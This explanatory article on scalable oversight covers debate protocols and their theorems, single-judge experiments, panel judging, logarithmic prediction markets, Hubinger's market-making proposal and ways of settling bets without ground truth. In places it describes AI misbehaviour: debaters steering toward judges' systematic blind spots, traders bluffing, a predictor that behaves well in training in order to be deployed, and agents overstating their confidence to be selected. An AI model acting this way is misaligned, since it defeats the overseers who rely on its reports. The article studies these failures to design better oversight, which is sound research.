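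The guarantee holds on average over many questions, and it assumes that training reaches an equilibrium in which the prover settles on a strategy first and the estimator responds to it. The amount of computation the estimator needs also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, so each round can have only a few. The first version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and the July 2026 version corrects it.

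The **instance-optimal protocol** from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) covers the same stable arguments with stronger guarantees. It lets the challenger pick subclaims partly at random. Suppose the lifetime claim holds if more than half of twelve creep tests support it, and the defender says that eight do. If the claim is false, at least two of the eight results must be false. A challenger that picks one of the eight at random has at least a one in four chance of picking a false one, even if it can't tell which are false. In the paper's terms, the argument has a sensitivity of 4.

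If the defender says that only seven tests support the claim, a single false result would overturn it and the sensitivity rises to 7. If the rules allow a sensitivity of at most 4, the challenger wins by pointing this out. In general, sensitivity is calculated by solving a standard optimisation problem, and the solution also gives how often the challenger should pick each subclaim.

Over *d* rounds, the challenger catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*, where ρ is now the highest sensitivity allowed. For three rounds with a limit of 4, that is 1 in 64, so a developer would have to run many debates. But the guarantee applies to every question, not only on average, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it can use human judgment only by asking it questions.

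Under their formula, long proofs in which every step must be right remain hard. Debaters can halve a 1,024-step proof ten times, but each halving has a sensitivity of 2, so the chance of catching a single error is 1/2¹⁰, the same as from checking one step at random. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having the debaters supply computer-checked proofs for mathematical claims and using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. Most of the turbine report consists of claims that rest on such evidence.

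### Experiments with a single judge

These theorems don't establish how well a real judge does with real debaters. The early experiments gave the debaters information that the judge lacked, usually a story that only they could read, and in several of them debate made judges more accurate. Debate could have helped just because the debaters quoted the story to the judge. In 2024 Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested weak AI judges on mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. Most of these tasks had no story to hide from the judge. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate's advantage over consultancy was weak or absent when the judge could see everything.

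The turbine reviewers are also in this situation, since they have the whole report but can't follow it. Elasky and colleagues designed their 2026 experiments for this case. A strong model (the proposer) wrote a solution to one of 976 programming problems or 120 visual logic puzzles and argued that the solution was correct. A second copy of the model (the critic) read the solution and could agree or disagree, so it never had to argue for something it thought false. A weaker judge saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, then decided whether the solution was correct. The consultancy condition had no critic.

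The researchers scored judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge gains little by always approving. They also read the judges' written reasoning to see how often judges who reached a correct verdict had checked the solution themselves.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
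|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the two pairings with no gain, critic and judge were about equally good at this, so the judge had nothing to learn from the critic. Those judges also tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. The strong model was better at checking solutions than at writing them in all five pairings, so that alone wasn't enough for debate to help.

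Where debate helped, judges approved incorrect solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. This is more useful for training than a drop in wrongful rejections would be, because approving a wrong answer does more damage there than rejecting a correct one. On the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second consultant didn't match debate for the pairing that benefited, so the extra computation alone probably doesn't explain the gain.

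Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and Elasky and colleagues present theirs as a hypothesis. The pairings that benefited were also the most capable ones. The size of the effect also depends on the prompt. With simpler instructions to the judge, the first Qwen pairing gained 7.3 points instead of 14.0. Still, an organization can easily test the condition before relying on debate. The turbine manufacturer could take old reports on blades that have since failed or survived, and see whether the critic sorts them better than the reviewers do.

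In the successful pairings, the judge became about as good as the critic but no better, scoring within 3 points of it. The critic erred mostly by approving incorrect solutions, and every member of a panel that read the same critique would see the same errors.

The rebuttals after the critic's first statement hardly mattered. In these pairings, judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. This is somewhat at odds with the theory, in which later rounds narrow the dispute. But one failing input is enough to show that a program is wrong, so these tasks may not have needed any narrowing. The result is therefore weak evidence about disputes that take ten rounds to reduce to something a reviewer can check. The experiments also did not train any debaters, and rebuttals might matter more when debaters are trained.

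### Where a panel would enter

All this work assumes a single judge, and most of the theory also assumes that judge is perfectly consistent. The 2018 proof models the judge as a fixed program. Prover-estimator debate and the instance-optimal protocol use an oracle, a black box that always gives the same answer to the same question. Irving and colleagues mention that a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges might reduce bias, but their proof doesn't include such a vote.

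The exception is a second version of doubly-efficient debate, in which the judge's answers are random. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate it with a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. The defender excludes a study as flawed and has to estimate what share of people would agree, say three quarters. If the challenger objects, a group of human raters answers the disputed question. The defender wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters, and otherwise the challenger wins.

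So the panel votes only at the end, on one narrow question, and its vote share is used in place of the oracle's probability. The nine turbine reviewers would vote on whether a gap in the calibration log invalidates the April tests, not on whether the blades will last. The proof requires far more than nine answers. When its conditions are met, the honest side wins at least three times in five, and repeating the debate and taking the majority result raises that figure.

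This guarantee depends on the raters' errors being random. The theorem treats each answer as an independent draw, so the vote share settles on a definite value as more raters answer. It also requires that small changes in the raters' probabilities change the conclusion by only a limited amount. Under those conditions, noise does little harm. But the theorem guarantees only that debate reaches the conclusion that a very long and careful procedure would reach by consulting the same raters. If the raters are wrong in the same direction, both the procedure and the debate will reach the wrong conclusion.

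Suppose the last question concerns the misleading chart from the previous section, which each reviewer reads correctly only one time in three. Two thirds of them will approve the false reading, so a defender that predicts "two thirds" is accurate and wins. Asking a thousand reviewers instead of nine only makes the defender more certain to win.

Buhl and colleagues rely on the same distinction when they outline a case that a system trained through debate would be safe. They expect random errors to average out over training, so they worry only about systematic ones. Their judge is an AI system that imitates human judgment, and they allow it to imitate an average over several people. By their reasoning, though, using a panel to reduce random error adds little in training, because training already averages that error out. A panel would have to include people with different blind spots to be worth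 using there. For a single decision, such as whether to make the blades, a panel is useful even if it only reduces random error.

There is some reason to expect debaters to seek out a judge's systematic errors, even if nobody intends it. In the experiment with handwritten digits, the judge's mistakes were fairly scattered when the pixels were random. When a liar could choose pixels, the successful lies clustered on 8 and 9, with a 5 passed off as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that in AI research, too, optimisation leaves behind the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch. A judge's error rate on ordinary questions may therefore be a poor guide to its error rate on the questions that trained debaters bring to the end of a debate.

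Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes a partial remedy. The challenger may overwrite the judge's answers on a small fraction ε of questions of its choice, so the defender can win only with an argument that would survive any set of judge errors of that size. This works in theory with unlimited computing power, but the proposal leaves open which set of questions ε is a fraction of. If it is the questions people normally face, debaters may steer toward unusual questions, nearly all of which fall within ε. A commenter raised the opposite worry, that everything relevant to one hard question may be such a small share of all questions that the challenger could overwrite all of it, making it impossible for an honest defender to win. Setting ε also requires some knowledge of how often judges are wrong. Irving replied that teams with more expertise and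 time could re-examine a sample of the judges' answers.

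## Market prices as pooled judgments

At the end of a debate, each turbine reviewer gives a verdict. In a market, reviewers give probabilities instead and are paid according to what later happens to the blades. We assume for now that a trusted test eventually settles every bet, although for many AI outputs such a test is the hardest part to arrange.

### Paying for an honest probability

The payment formula has to be chosen carefully because some formulas reward exaggeration. Suppose the manufacturer pays each reviewer $100 times the probability they gave to the actual outcome. A reviewer who thinks the blades have a 70% chance of lasting expects to earn $58 by reporting 70% (0.7 × $70 + 0.3 × $30), but $70 by reporting 100%.

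Under a **proper scoring rule**, a person who wants the highest expected payment does best by reporting what they believe. The most common one in prediction markets is the logarithmic rule, which pays

a + b ln(*r*),

where *r* is the probability the person gave to the answer that proved right, and *a* and *b* are constants. With both constants at $100, the same reviewer expects about $39 from reporting 0.7, $31 from reporting 0.5 and $24 from reporting 0.9. A reviewer who claims certainty and turns out to be wrong owes an unlimited amount.

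If the reviewer believes the probability is *p* and reports *r*, the expected payment is a + b[*p* ln *r* + (1−*p*) ln(1−*r*)]. Its slope with respect to *r* is proportional to *p*/*r* − (1−*p*)/(1−*r*), which is positive when *r* is below *p*, zero when they are equal and negative when *r* is above *p*, so the expected payment is highest when the reviewer reports *p*.

### From a scoring rule to a market

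If the manufacturer pays nine reviewers separately, it pays nine times and still has nine numbers to reconcile. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, avoids both problems by having everyone share one forecast. Anyone may replace the current probability with a new one, receiving the score for the new number and paying the score owed to whoever set the old one. Under the logarithmic rule, a trader who moves the probability of the correct answer from *p* to *p′* receives b ln(*p′*/*p*), for a constant b, which is negative if the trader lowered that probability (*A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning*, 2010). The payments in between cancel, so the sponsor pays only the difference between the scores of the last forecast and the first, however many people trade.

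This is the LMSR. In practice people buy and sell shares, each of which pays $1 if its answer proves right. Let *q*ᵢ be the number of shares of answer *i* that traders hold between them. The program keeps a running total

C(*q*) = b ln(Σ exp(*q*ᵢ/b))

and charges each trader the amount by which the trade raises it. The price of the next small fraction of a share is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*q*ᵢ/b) / Σ exp(*q*ⱼ/b).

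The prices of all the answers add up to 1, and an answer's price rises as people buy shares in it. Chen and Pennock (2010) explain in *Designing Markets for Prediction* that a trader earns the same profit in the share version as in the scoring version, whichever answer turns out to be correct.

### One trade, worked through

In a market on whether the blades will last, with b = 100 and nobody holding any shares, both prices are 0.5 and the running total is 100 ln 2, or $69.31. A reviewer who thinks the blades have a 90% chance of lasting buys "yes" shares until the price reaches 0.9. This happens when exp(*q*/100) equals 9, at about 220 shares. The running total is then 100 ln 10, or $230.26, so the shares cost about $161.

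If the blades last, the shares pay $220 and the reviewer makes $59. If they don't, the reviewer loses the $161. With a 90% chance that the blades last, the expected profit is about $37. The table compares this with stopping earlier or going further.

| Price after the trade | Shares bought | Cost | Profit if the blades last | Expected profit at a belief of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 139 | $92 | $47 | $33 |
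| 0.90 | 220 | $161 | $59 | $37 |
| 0.95 | 294 | $230 | $64 | $35 |
| 0.99 | 460 | $391 | $68 | $22 |

It pays to stop at 0.9 because a share bought below that price costs less than 90 cents and is worth 90 cents on average, while every share after that costs more than it is worth. The $37 is also b times a standard measure of information, the relative entropy between the reviewer's belief and the old price:

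100 × [0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5)] ≈ 36.8

A reviewer who agrees with the current price adds no information and expects to earn nothing.

When a market with *n* answers opens at equal prices, the sponsor can lose at most b ln *n*, which is $69 here. *Evidence Markets* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the traders end up certain of the correct answer. Hanson notes that a sponsor who already has an opinion can lower the expected cost by opening the market at the probability they believe. This makes the worst-case loss larger. If this market opened at 0.8 and the less likely answer proved right, the sponsor could lose $161.

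Now suppose the engineer who knows that the test rig drifts sees the price at 0.9, thinks it should be 0.3 and moves it there. If the blades fail, the engineer makes $195. The first reviewer's loss covers $161 of that, so the sponsor pays only $34 for a much better forecast.

### How the price combines opinions

If every trader has enough money and trades according to the theory, the final price is the last trader's belief, not an average of all the traders' beliefs. The price reflects what the other eight believe only if the last trader has learned from their trades.

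A market can work very well with independent reviewers, because each approval doubles the odds, as a vote would. The first approval moves the price from 0.5 to 0.67, the second to 0.80 and the third to 0.89. Each rejection moves it back one step. After six approvals and three rejections, the price is 0.89, which matches the 8 to 1 odds from a six-to-three vote. The profit from being right shrinks from $29 for the first approval to $18 for the second and $11 for the third, because each moves the price less.

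But if the ninth reviewer ignores the price and trades only on a private opinion, the final price loses the information from the other eight. And if the reviewers share the same mistake but treat one another as independent, the price becomes far too extreme. A vote doesn't depend on how well the voters interpret one another. Experiments are needed to measure how much private information real traders get into a price.

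### What honest trading requires

Chen and Pennock state the LMSR's guarantee of honesty for a risk-neutral trader who takes part only once. The guarantee also assumes that the trader has no stake in the price outside the market.

A risk-neutral trader cares only about average profit. In the example, such a trader would risk $161 to make $59, which many people would refuse to do even at good odds. A reviewer with a total wealth of $200 who valued every doubling of it equally would stop at a price of about 0.80. A reviewer with only $50 to bet couldn't push the price past 0.70, whatever they believed. (*Budget Constraints in Prediction Markets* (2015) studies traders with limited budgets.) AI traders may come closer to risk neutrality, since a developer can give them plenty of play money and train them on average profit.

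Hanson adds that a dollar must be worth the same to the trader whichever answer proves right. A reviewer who would lose their job if the blades failed might buy "no" shares as insurance, even if they expect the blades to last.

Traders who can trade more than once may earn more by bluffing. Suppose the engineer puts the chance that the blades will last at 0.1 and the market opens at 0.5. Selling honestly, until the price reaches 0.1, would earn an expected $37. The engineer could instead buy "yes" until the price reached 0.6, at an expected loss of $18. If the other reviewers took this as good news and bought until the price reached 0.9, the engineer could then sell until it fell to 0.1, for an expected gain of $176.

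Sensible traders would learn to distrust such moves, and *Gaming prediction markets* (Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2009) covers when bluffing is still profitable. According to Chen and Pennock, the result is that honest trading at the first opportunity is the only equilibrium if the traders' signals are independent once the true answer is fixed, which is the independence Condorcet's theorem assumes. Honest trading is not an equilibrium if the signals are unconditionally independent, as when each trader holds a separate piece of a puzzle. An engineer who knows about the rig and a statistician who knows about the sampling look more like this second case, which is unfortunate because that is where pooling would be most useful.

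The manufacturer could let each reviewer trade only once, in a fixed order. This removes the reason to bluff, but a reviewer who goes early can't respond to what later trades reveal. Chen and Pennock also report laboratory experiments by Jain and Sami in which participants pooled their information better when the order of trading was fixed than when they chose when to trade.

An outside stake can easily outweigh the market's incentives. If a reviewer thinks the chances are even, pushing the price from 0.5 to 0.8 costs only $22 on average, so a bonus that depends on the blades launching could make it worthwhile. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2011), in *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, analysed an LMSR with two traders, one of whom may have such a stake. In many equilibria, that trader can still reveal good information credibly by making a trade too costly to be worth making without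 that information. But if the stake is large enough and the other trader is unsure whether it exists, such trades are no longer credible.

### Hubinger's market making

A price also doesn't include reasons, so the other reviewers can see that the engineer sold but not why. In Hubinger's 2020 proposal, by contrast, arguments move the price. One model, the predictor, forecasts the judge's final opinion, and another, the adversary, writes arguments to shift that forecast. The scheme has only one judge, so it doesn't pool opinions as an LMSR does.

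In *AI safety via market making*, the predictor estimates the probability that the judge will answer yes to a yes-or-no question. The adversary may query the predictor while writing its arguments. Once the prediction settles or the two models reach a fixed limit, the judge reads all the arguments and gives a final probability.

If the judge's final probability is *p\** and the predictor gave *pₜ* at some step, the predictor's loss for that step is −*p\** ln *pₜ* − (1−*p\**) ln(1−*pₜ*). This is the logarithmic scoring rule again, with the judge's final opinion in place of the test on the blades, so the bet can be settled without waiting two years. The adversary's reward is the distance between consecutive predictions.

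For the turbine report, the predictor might begin at 0.7. The adversary points out the gap in the calibration log, and the prediction falls to 0.3. The adversary then points to a second thermometer that agreed with the first, and the prediction rises to 0.6. If no other argument changes the prediction, the process stops there. After enough training, the predictor should start at 0.6, because it has learned which arguments would come up.

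Hubinger requires both models to be myopic, meaning that they pursue only the current step's reward. A model that plans ahead could gain from something like bluffing. Suppose one decisive argument would move the prediction from 0.5 to 0.9. A myopic adversary uses it immediately for a reward of 0.4. An adversary that plans ahead might first use a misleading argument to push the prediction down to 0.3, then use the decisive one, for a total reward of 0.8. An earlier scheme by Katja Grace, which rewarded a liar for every change of mind, had a similar weakness. Paul Christiano gave up on it because the liar could get more reward by releasing information in tiny pieces.

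The predictor needs to be myopic for other reasons too. A prediction can influence what it predicts, so a predictor that planned ahead could favor predictions that tend to come true because it made them. It might also behave well during training just to be deployed. Hubinger proposes having the judge, with the predictor's help, estimate how likely each model is to be planning ahead, and penalizing the model accordingly.

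Hubinger thinks the main advantage of market making over debate is that unwanted planning should be easier to detect. A debater has to plan across a whole debate, so a developer would need to verify that its planning stops when the debate does. In market making, any planning beyond a single step is a warning sign. As a further safeguard, the adversary can question a saved copy of itself from an earlier step. If the earlier argument was a lie, exposing it swings the prediction back and earns the adversary a reward.

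### How far it could reach in theory

Debate between perfect players reaches PSPACE. Hubinger's follow-up post, *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, argues that market making can reach R, the class of yes-or-no questions that some computer program is guaranteed to answer, however long it takes.

An example from the comments on the original post illustrates the idea. A judge who can add only two numbers at a time wants the total of 3, 5, 4 and 7. The judge will accept only one kind of argument, which splits the list in half and adds the predictor's totals for the two halves. Here the predictor gives 8 for the first half and 11 for the second, so the argument is that 8 + 11 = 19. The judge checks that sum and trusts the predictor's totals for the halves. If the predictor is right about every shorter list, this argument leads to the right total, and the adversary could exploit any other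 prediction. The judge can check a list of one number directly, and the predictor's reliability extends from there to longer and longer lists.

For the full result, Hubinger replaces the list with a running program. The judge checks one step of the program and trusts the predictor about the rest. The program's memory may grow too large for the judge to read, so the arguments have to contain pointers, which refer to long texts without reproducing them. Without pointers, the proof covers only EXP, the questions a computer can answer in exponential time.

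The comparison with PSPACE makes market making look a little stronger than it should. The updated list in *Weak HCH accesses EXP* puts debate with cross-examination at NEXP, a class that includes EXP. It also lists R for a quite different proposal, in which a model learns to imitate a human who can consult it. These figures are only lower bounds. Most of the power seems to come from letting the judge rely on the model's answers to smaller questions. One commenter thought debate would reach R too under the same assumption. Hubinger replied that a similar proof for debate had failed because the judge has to be able to read the argument.

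The proof also assumes a perfect predictor. If a real predictor is right about each step 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get every step of a 100-step chain right only about 37% of the time. The commenter doubted that training would reliably reward the correct answer under those conditions.

### Objections and replies

Hubinger proposed citing the predictor's own answers after a commenter objected that a debate judge only has to tell which of two arguments is better, whereas Hubinger's judge must reach the right conclusion from the arguments. Adding up *N* numbers would take about log *N* steps in a debate but about *N* in market making. By that reasoning, market making reaches only NP. Citing the predictor solves this in theory, but the commenter replied that a half-trained predictor is often wrong, so the judge would be trusting bad answers and training the model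 on the results.

Arguments could also be circular. The adversary might defend 8 − 5 = 2 by citing the predictor's claim that 2 + 5 = 8, and defend that by citing 8 − 5 = 2. In the turbine example, it might justify the rig's readings by the creep model and the creep model by the readings. Hubinger replied that for any question a computer can settle, the judge could in principle insist that every argument rest on simpler claims. The commenter thought this unrealistic in practice, and another participant noted that it may not be obvious which claim is simpler outside arithmetic. Debate offers some protection, since an opponent can point out a circular argument if it is short enough to fit in the transcript.

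The most serious dispute was over whether training would settle on the truth at all. Suppose a judge must estimate how many coins in a long row are heads, but can look at only one at a time and counts each unseen coin as half a head. If the predictor gives the true total from the start and never changes its answer, the adversary earns nothing. The adversary does better by revealing coins at random, because each coin shifts the judge's estimate by half a head and the direction of the next shift is unpredictable.

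Hubinger answered that such an adversary isn't myopic in the required sense, because it accounts for how its own habits have shaped the predictor. When asked how to train a myopic one, Hubinger suggested rewarding each step separately, which at least creates no incentive to look beyond that step, but conceded that this guarantees nothing without an extra constraint. It was still unknown whether the proposed constraint would work. The commenter still expected training to fail on the coins, and thought convergence would be easier to prove for debate because one debater's gain is the other's loss.

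Some questions may take people a very long time to settle. One participant asked what the predictor would have done in 1690 with the question of whether liberal democracy is a good idea, which people still argue about. Hubinger wanted the process to stop only when the prediction had settled, but couldn't say how a predictor would behave on a question that needed longer than any in its training. Hubinger guessed that most training set-ups of this kind would produce a deceptive model, or at least not the intended one, and presented the scheme as a good target for training, though how to reach it was still unsolved.

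The adversary might also win by persuading the judge to stop reading. The prediction would then be perfectly stable but mean very little. The commenter who raised this problem acknowledged that debate seems to share it.

### Experiments so far

The two implementations published so far can't settle these disputes, because neither trains the models on Hubinger's losses. *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making* (Holmes, 2024) presents a toy version to show that existing open models could play the two roles. It omits the reinforcement learning, and Holmes acknowledges that it doesn't evaluate whether the proposal works.

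Gho and colleagues built on that version and tested it much more widely, again with prompts alone and one model in both roles. Their five test sets were TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions; CommonsenseQA 2.0, which covers everyday knowledge; Scruples, which covers real-life moral dilemmas; and the justice and commonsense parts of ETHICS, a moral reasoning test. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the model's first answer to its last.

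| Family | TruthfulQA | Scruples | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | ETHICS, commonsense | ETHICS, justice | Model and test pairs with a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (5 models) | +2.7 | +1.2 | +1.0 | +1.8 | −1.0 | 11 of 25 |
| Qwen (7 models) | +6.1 | +6.1 | +6.7 | +6.0 | +10.0 | 2 of 35 |
| Llama (4 models) | +5.0 | +1.1 | +0.9 | +0.7 | −0.9 | 9 of 20 |

Results varied widely around these averages. Qwen 8B gained 11 to 18 points on every test, while the two open-weight GPT models each lost accuracy on four of the five tests. Llama's gain on TruthfulQA came almost entirely from its largest model, which improved by 17 points. The other three Llama models gained about 1 point on average.

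It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the market structure, because the baseline is a single answer while the full procedure can call the model about twenty times. A majority vote over twenty answers would have been a fairer comparison, particularly since *Debate or Vote* found that voting explains most of the gain from multi-agent debate. The stopping rule is also loose, since predictions of 0.42, 0.55 and 0.60 count as settled even though they fall on both sides of 0.5. Finally, the trader was instructed to write one sentence and not to make anything up, so the experiment couldn't show how the predictor handles lies.

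Gho and colleagues nevertheless conclude that market making beats debate, with accuracy up to 8% higher. Their evidence is weak. They don't give the rules of the debates, name a judge or report any debate scores. In their discussion they call the advantage consistent, but in their conclusion they say only that market making was equal or better, and add that debate produced larger relative gains in some configurations. If so, market making may have finished ahead in those cases simply because it started from better first answers.

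## Resolution: settling bets when nobody can check the answer

An election market settles soon after the last trade, when everyone knows who won, and each winning share pays a dollar. The turbine manufacturer has no such event to settle a market on its blades. It needs its nine reviewers, or a market, because it has no cheap way to find out whether the blades last 20,000 hours.

The manufacturer still needs a way to decide which traders get paid. It can wait for a later outcome, audit a random sample of claims, ask a panel for a verdict, or pay traders according to how well they agree with each other. The choice determines what traders try to forecast, and therefore what the price means.

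### Waiting for the outcome

Waiting for the outcome on the blades ties up the traders' money for more than two years, and the outcome may never be known. If the manufacturer rejects the alloy because the bet's price is low, the blades won't be made and nobody will learn how long they would have lasted.

In other cases the outcome becomes known but makes the reward worthless. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of a company that asks people to forecast its own bankruptcy and pays them at the end of the quarter. They can collect only if the company survives, so their best strategy is to report a zero chance of bankruptcy. Reviewers whose employer would go under if the blades failed have a similar incentive.

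Even when a bet is about a public event, somebody has to declare what happened. In June 2026 a $345 million market on a peace deal with Iran was stuck (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck*). The contract required a "permanent" peace, and the two sides had reached an interim agreement. The next month the Turkish news site Haberler reported that two traders had sued Polymarket for settling a market on bitcoin sales by the company Strategy as "no" (*Polymarket'in kararı iki yatırımcıyı mahkemeye taşıdı*, 2026). The traders say Strategy had disclosed in an official filing that it sold 32 bitcoins. A day later, *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) covered what appears to be the same lawsuit, which alleges that Polymarket's settlement process is open to manipulation.

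The turbine claim could cause a similar fight over whether the blades ran "at operating temperature" if the thermometer on the test rig read too high. Hundreds of thousands of dollars in bets might depend on the answer, so whoever decides it would be the obvious person to lobby or bribe.

Platforms with thousands of markets can't send each one to a committee, so some developers have tried using language models as settlement oracles, systems that declare a market's outcome. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) tested three models (one from OpenAI, DeepSeek-V3, and Llama-3.3-70B) on 1,189 Kalshi questions that had already closed. All three read the same search results and only had to determine what had happened.

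The three models were each right 81% to 82% of the time, and a vote weighted by their stated confidence was right 83.4% of the time. Three equally accurate models with independent errors would reach about 91%. But the correlations between these models' errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, so together they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. When the models read each other's reasoning and answered again, accuracy fell to 76.1%. Kota attributes the drop to confidently wrong models persuading the others to abandon correct answers.

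Kota proposes that the models settle only the questions on which they agree with high confidence. They were right on 97.9% of those, but those were only 47% of the questions. People would have to step in on the rest, where the models' vote was right roughly 70% of the time. Accuracy varied a lot by subject, from 93% on sports to 58% on questions about companies. All of these questions had answers that a search engine might find, unlike questions about a new alloy. Kota used Kalshi's settlements as the answer key, so if Kalshi settled a question wrongly, the models that got it right were marked wrong.

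### Auditing a random sample

An audit is an expensive check that everyone trusts. Suppose the manufacturer gets 1,000 claims about alloys a year and can afford to test 20 of them, or 2%. It opens an LMSR market on each claim with b = 100, cancels the bets on the 980 untested claims, and multiplies all gains and losses on the other 20 by 50. (Markets on whether scientific studies will replicate work in a similar way when researchers repeat only some of the studies.)

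The table uses the example from the previous section, in which a reviewer believes a claim is 90% likely to be true and moves the price from 0.5 to 0.9.

| | Every claim tested | 2% tested, payoffs × 50 | 2% tested, payoffs unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's expected profit | $37 | $37 | $0.74 |
| Standard deviation of that profit | $66 | $533 | $11 |
| Reviewer's loss if wrong and tested | $161 | $8,047 | $161 |
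| Manufacturer's largest loss on one claim | $69 | $3,466 | $69 |

Multiplying the payouts by 50 exactly offsets the 1-in-50 chance of a test, so 0.9 is still the best price to stop at. But the variance is about 65 times as large, and the reviewer now needs $8,047 to cover the bet. Few reviewers would put up that much for an expected $37. The manufacturer's position is easier, since 20 losses of $3,466 come to the same total as 1,000 losses of $69.

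Honesty doesn't require the scaling because, as Lehmann points out, a proper scoring rule still rewards honesty even if it might not be applied. But 74 cents is too little to get someone to read 300 pages, and a very small outside stake would outweigh it. AI traders might cope better with the scaled version. A model that made the same trade in all 1,000 markets would expect to earn about $37,000, with a standard deviation of $17,000 if the outcomes were independent. In training, though, that variance would make the reward signal noisier.

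This calculation fails if traders can guess which claims the manufacturer will test. Suppose half the claims concern 1,000 hours of use, half concern 20,000, and everyone knows the manufacturer only has time for the short tests. Testing 2% of all claims then means testing 4% of the short ones and none of the long ones, so the expected profit doubles to $74 on a short claim and drops to zero on a long one. Traders will study the short claims and either neglect the long ones or trade on them for whatever outside reasons they have. Worse, the audits will make the market look accurate, because they never check the prices that nobody worked on.

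The manufacturer can use different audit rates for different claims, as long as no rate is zero and it divides each payoff by that claim's rate. A bet on a long claim with a 0.5% chance of being tested would pay 200 times the usual amount if the test happened. The choice of which claims to test also can't depend on the trades. If the manufacturer tested only claims priced above 0.8, a trader with a bad bet could push the price to 0.79 and cancel the bet.

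In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built these precautions into a scheme called Audited Pivot Scoring. It uses audits in the same way, though it isn't a market. Several AI agents each submit a piece of work and state how likely it is to be useful, and a coordinator picks the agents that state the highest probabilities. Agents benefit from being picked, so they have a reason to exaggerate.

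A proper scoring rule alone doesn't stop agents from overstating their probabilities to get picked. Under the quadratic rule in the study, overstating a probability by *d* lowers an agent's expected scoring reward by *d*². If being picked is worth 0.04 in the same units, an agent just below the cutoff can profitably overstate by almost 0.2. Audited Pivot Scoring therefore subtracts the value of being picked and charges each agent for the opportunities its selection takes from others. It then pays for accurate probabilities and for work that the auditor finds useful, dividing both payments by the audit rate. The auditor draws the sample after the agents have reported and includes work that the coordinator passed over.

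The researchers tested six agents, running on Qwen and DeepSeek models, on 200 web searches. When selection was the only reward, the agents raised their stated confidence by 0.22 on average, and 96% of the eligible ones crossed the cutoff. Adding a proper scoring rule reduced the increase to 0.07, but 52% still crossed the cutoff.

In another test, a tool showed each agent the expected payoff of every report it could make. With the scoring rule alone, 75% crossed the cutoff, compared with 0.8% under Audited Pivot Scoring. But a simpler scheme that only subtracted the value of selection and added a scoring rule reduced this to 2.1%. It also led to the right selection more often, on 92.5% of searches against 85.5%. The extra charge in Audited Pivot Scoring seems to help mainly when agents calculate their payoffs imprecisely. In a simulation of this, it cut wrong selections from 18.6% to 11.2%.

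Because the tool did the calculations, the test doesn't establish that models would respond to the scheme unaided. Zhou and colleagues also found that, at a 10% audit rate, the variance of payments was 15 times as high as with full audits in one set of tasks and 30 times as high in another. The scheme assumes that agents don't collude and that the operator knows how much agents value being selected.

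### Letting a panel decide

For many AI outputs, such as advice on public policy, no trusted test exists at any price. The sponsor could instead ask a panel for a verdict and pay traders based on it. But a trader who wants to make money will then forecast the panel's verdict, even if they expect it to be wrong.

John Maynard Keynes described this problem in 1936, when he compared professional investing to a newspaper contest. Readers pick the prettiest faces from a page of photographs, and the prize goes to the reader whose picks come closest to the average choice. To win, a reader has to ignore their own taste and guess what the others will choose. A market settled by a panel differs slightly because the judges needn't be traders, but traders have a similar incentive to predict the panel's verdict instead of relying on their own view of the answer.

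Suppose the claim about the blades is false and the report contains the misleading chart, which each of the nine reviewers reads correctly only one time in three. Their majority will approve the claim with probability 85.5%. An engineer outside the panel knows both facts. If the market opens at 0.5 and the engineer honestly moves the price to 0.1, the engineer loses an expected $129. Moving it to 0.855 instead earns an expected $28. The market would then accurately forecast the panel's verdict, but a manufacturer who relied on the price would make blades that fail.

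Random mistakes by the panel do less damage. If the panel gets one claim in ten wrong, whichever answer is true, a trader who is 90% sure of a claim will stop buying at a price of 0.82 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A sponsor who knows the error rate can convert that price back to 0.9. The sponsor can't do this when the panel's mistakes depend on the content of the report, unless the sponsor already knows which reports mislead the panel.

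A panel-settled market can still save money, because the panel could rule on just 20 of 1,000 claims, chosen at random, and prices would forecast its rulings on the other 980. If the panel is clearly better informed than the traders, those forecasts may be nearly as good as forecasts of the truth. Lehmann describes an experiment by Karger and colleagues with 1,284 people. One group expected to be paid for predicting real outcomes, and another for predicting the forecasts of a team with a strong record. The second group was slightly less accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant. The difficulty for scalable oversight is finding a panel that knows more than the AI systems betting on its verdict.

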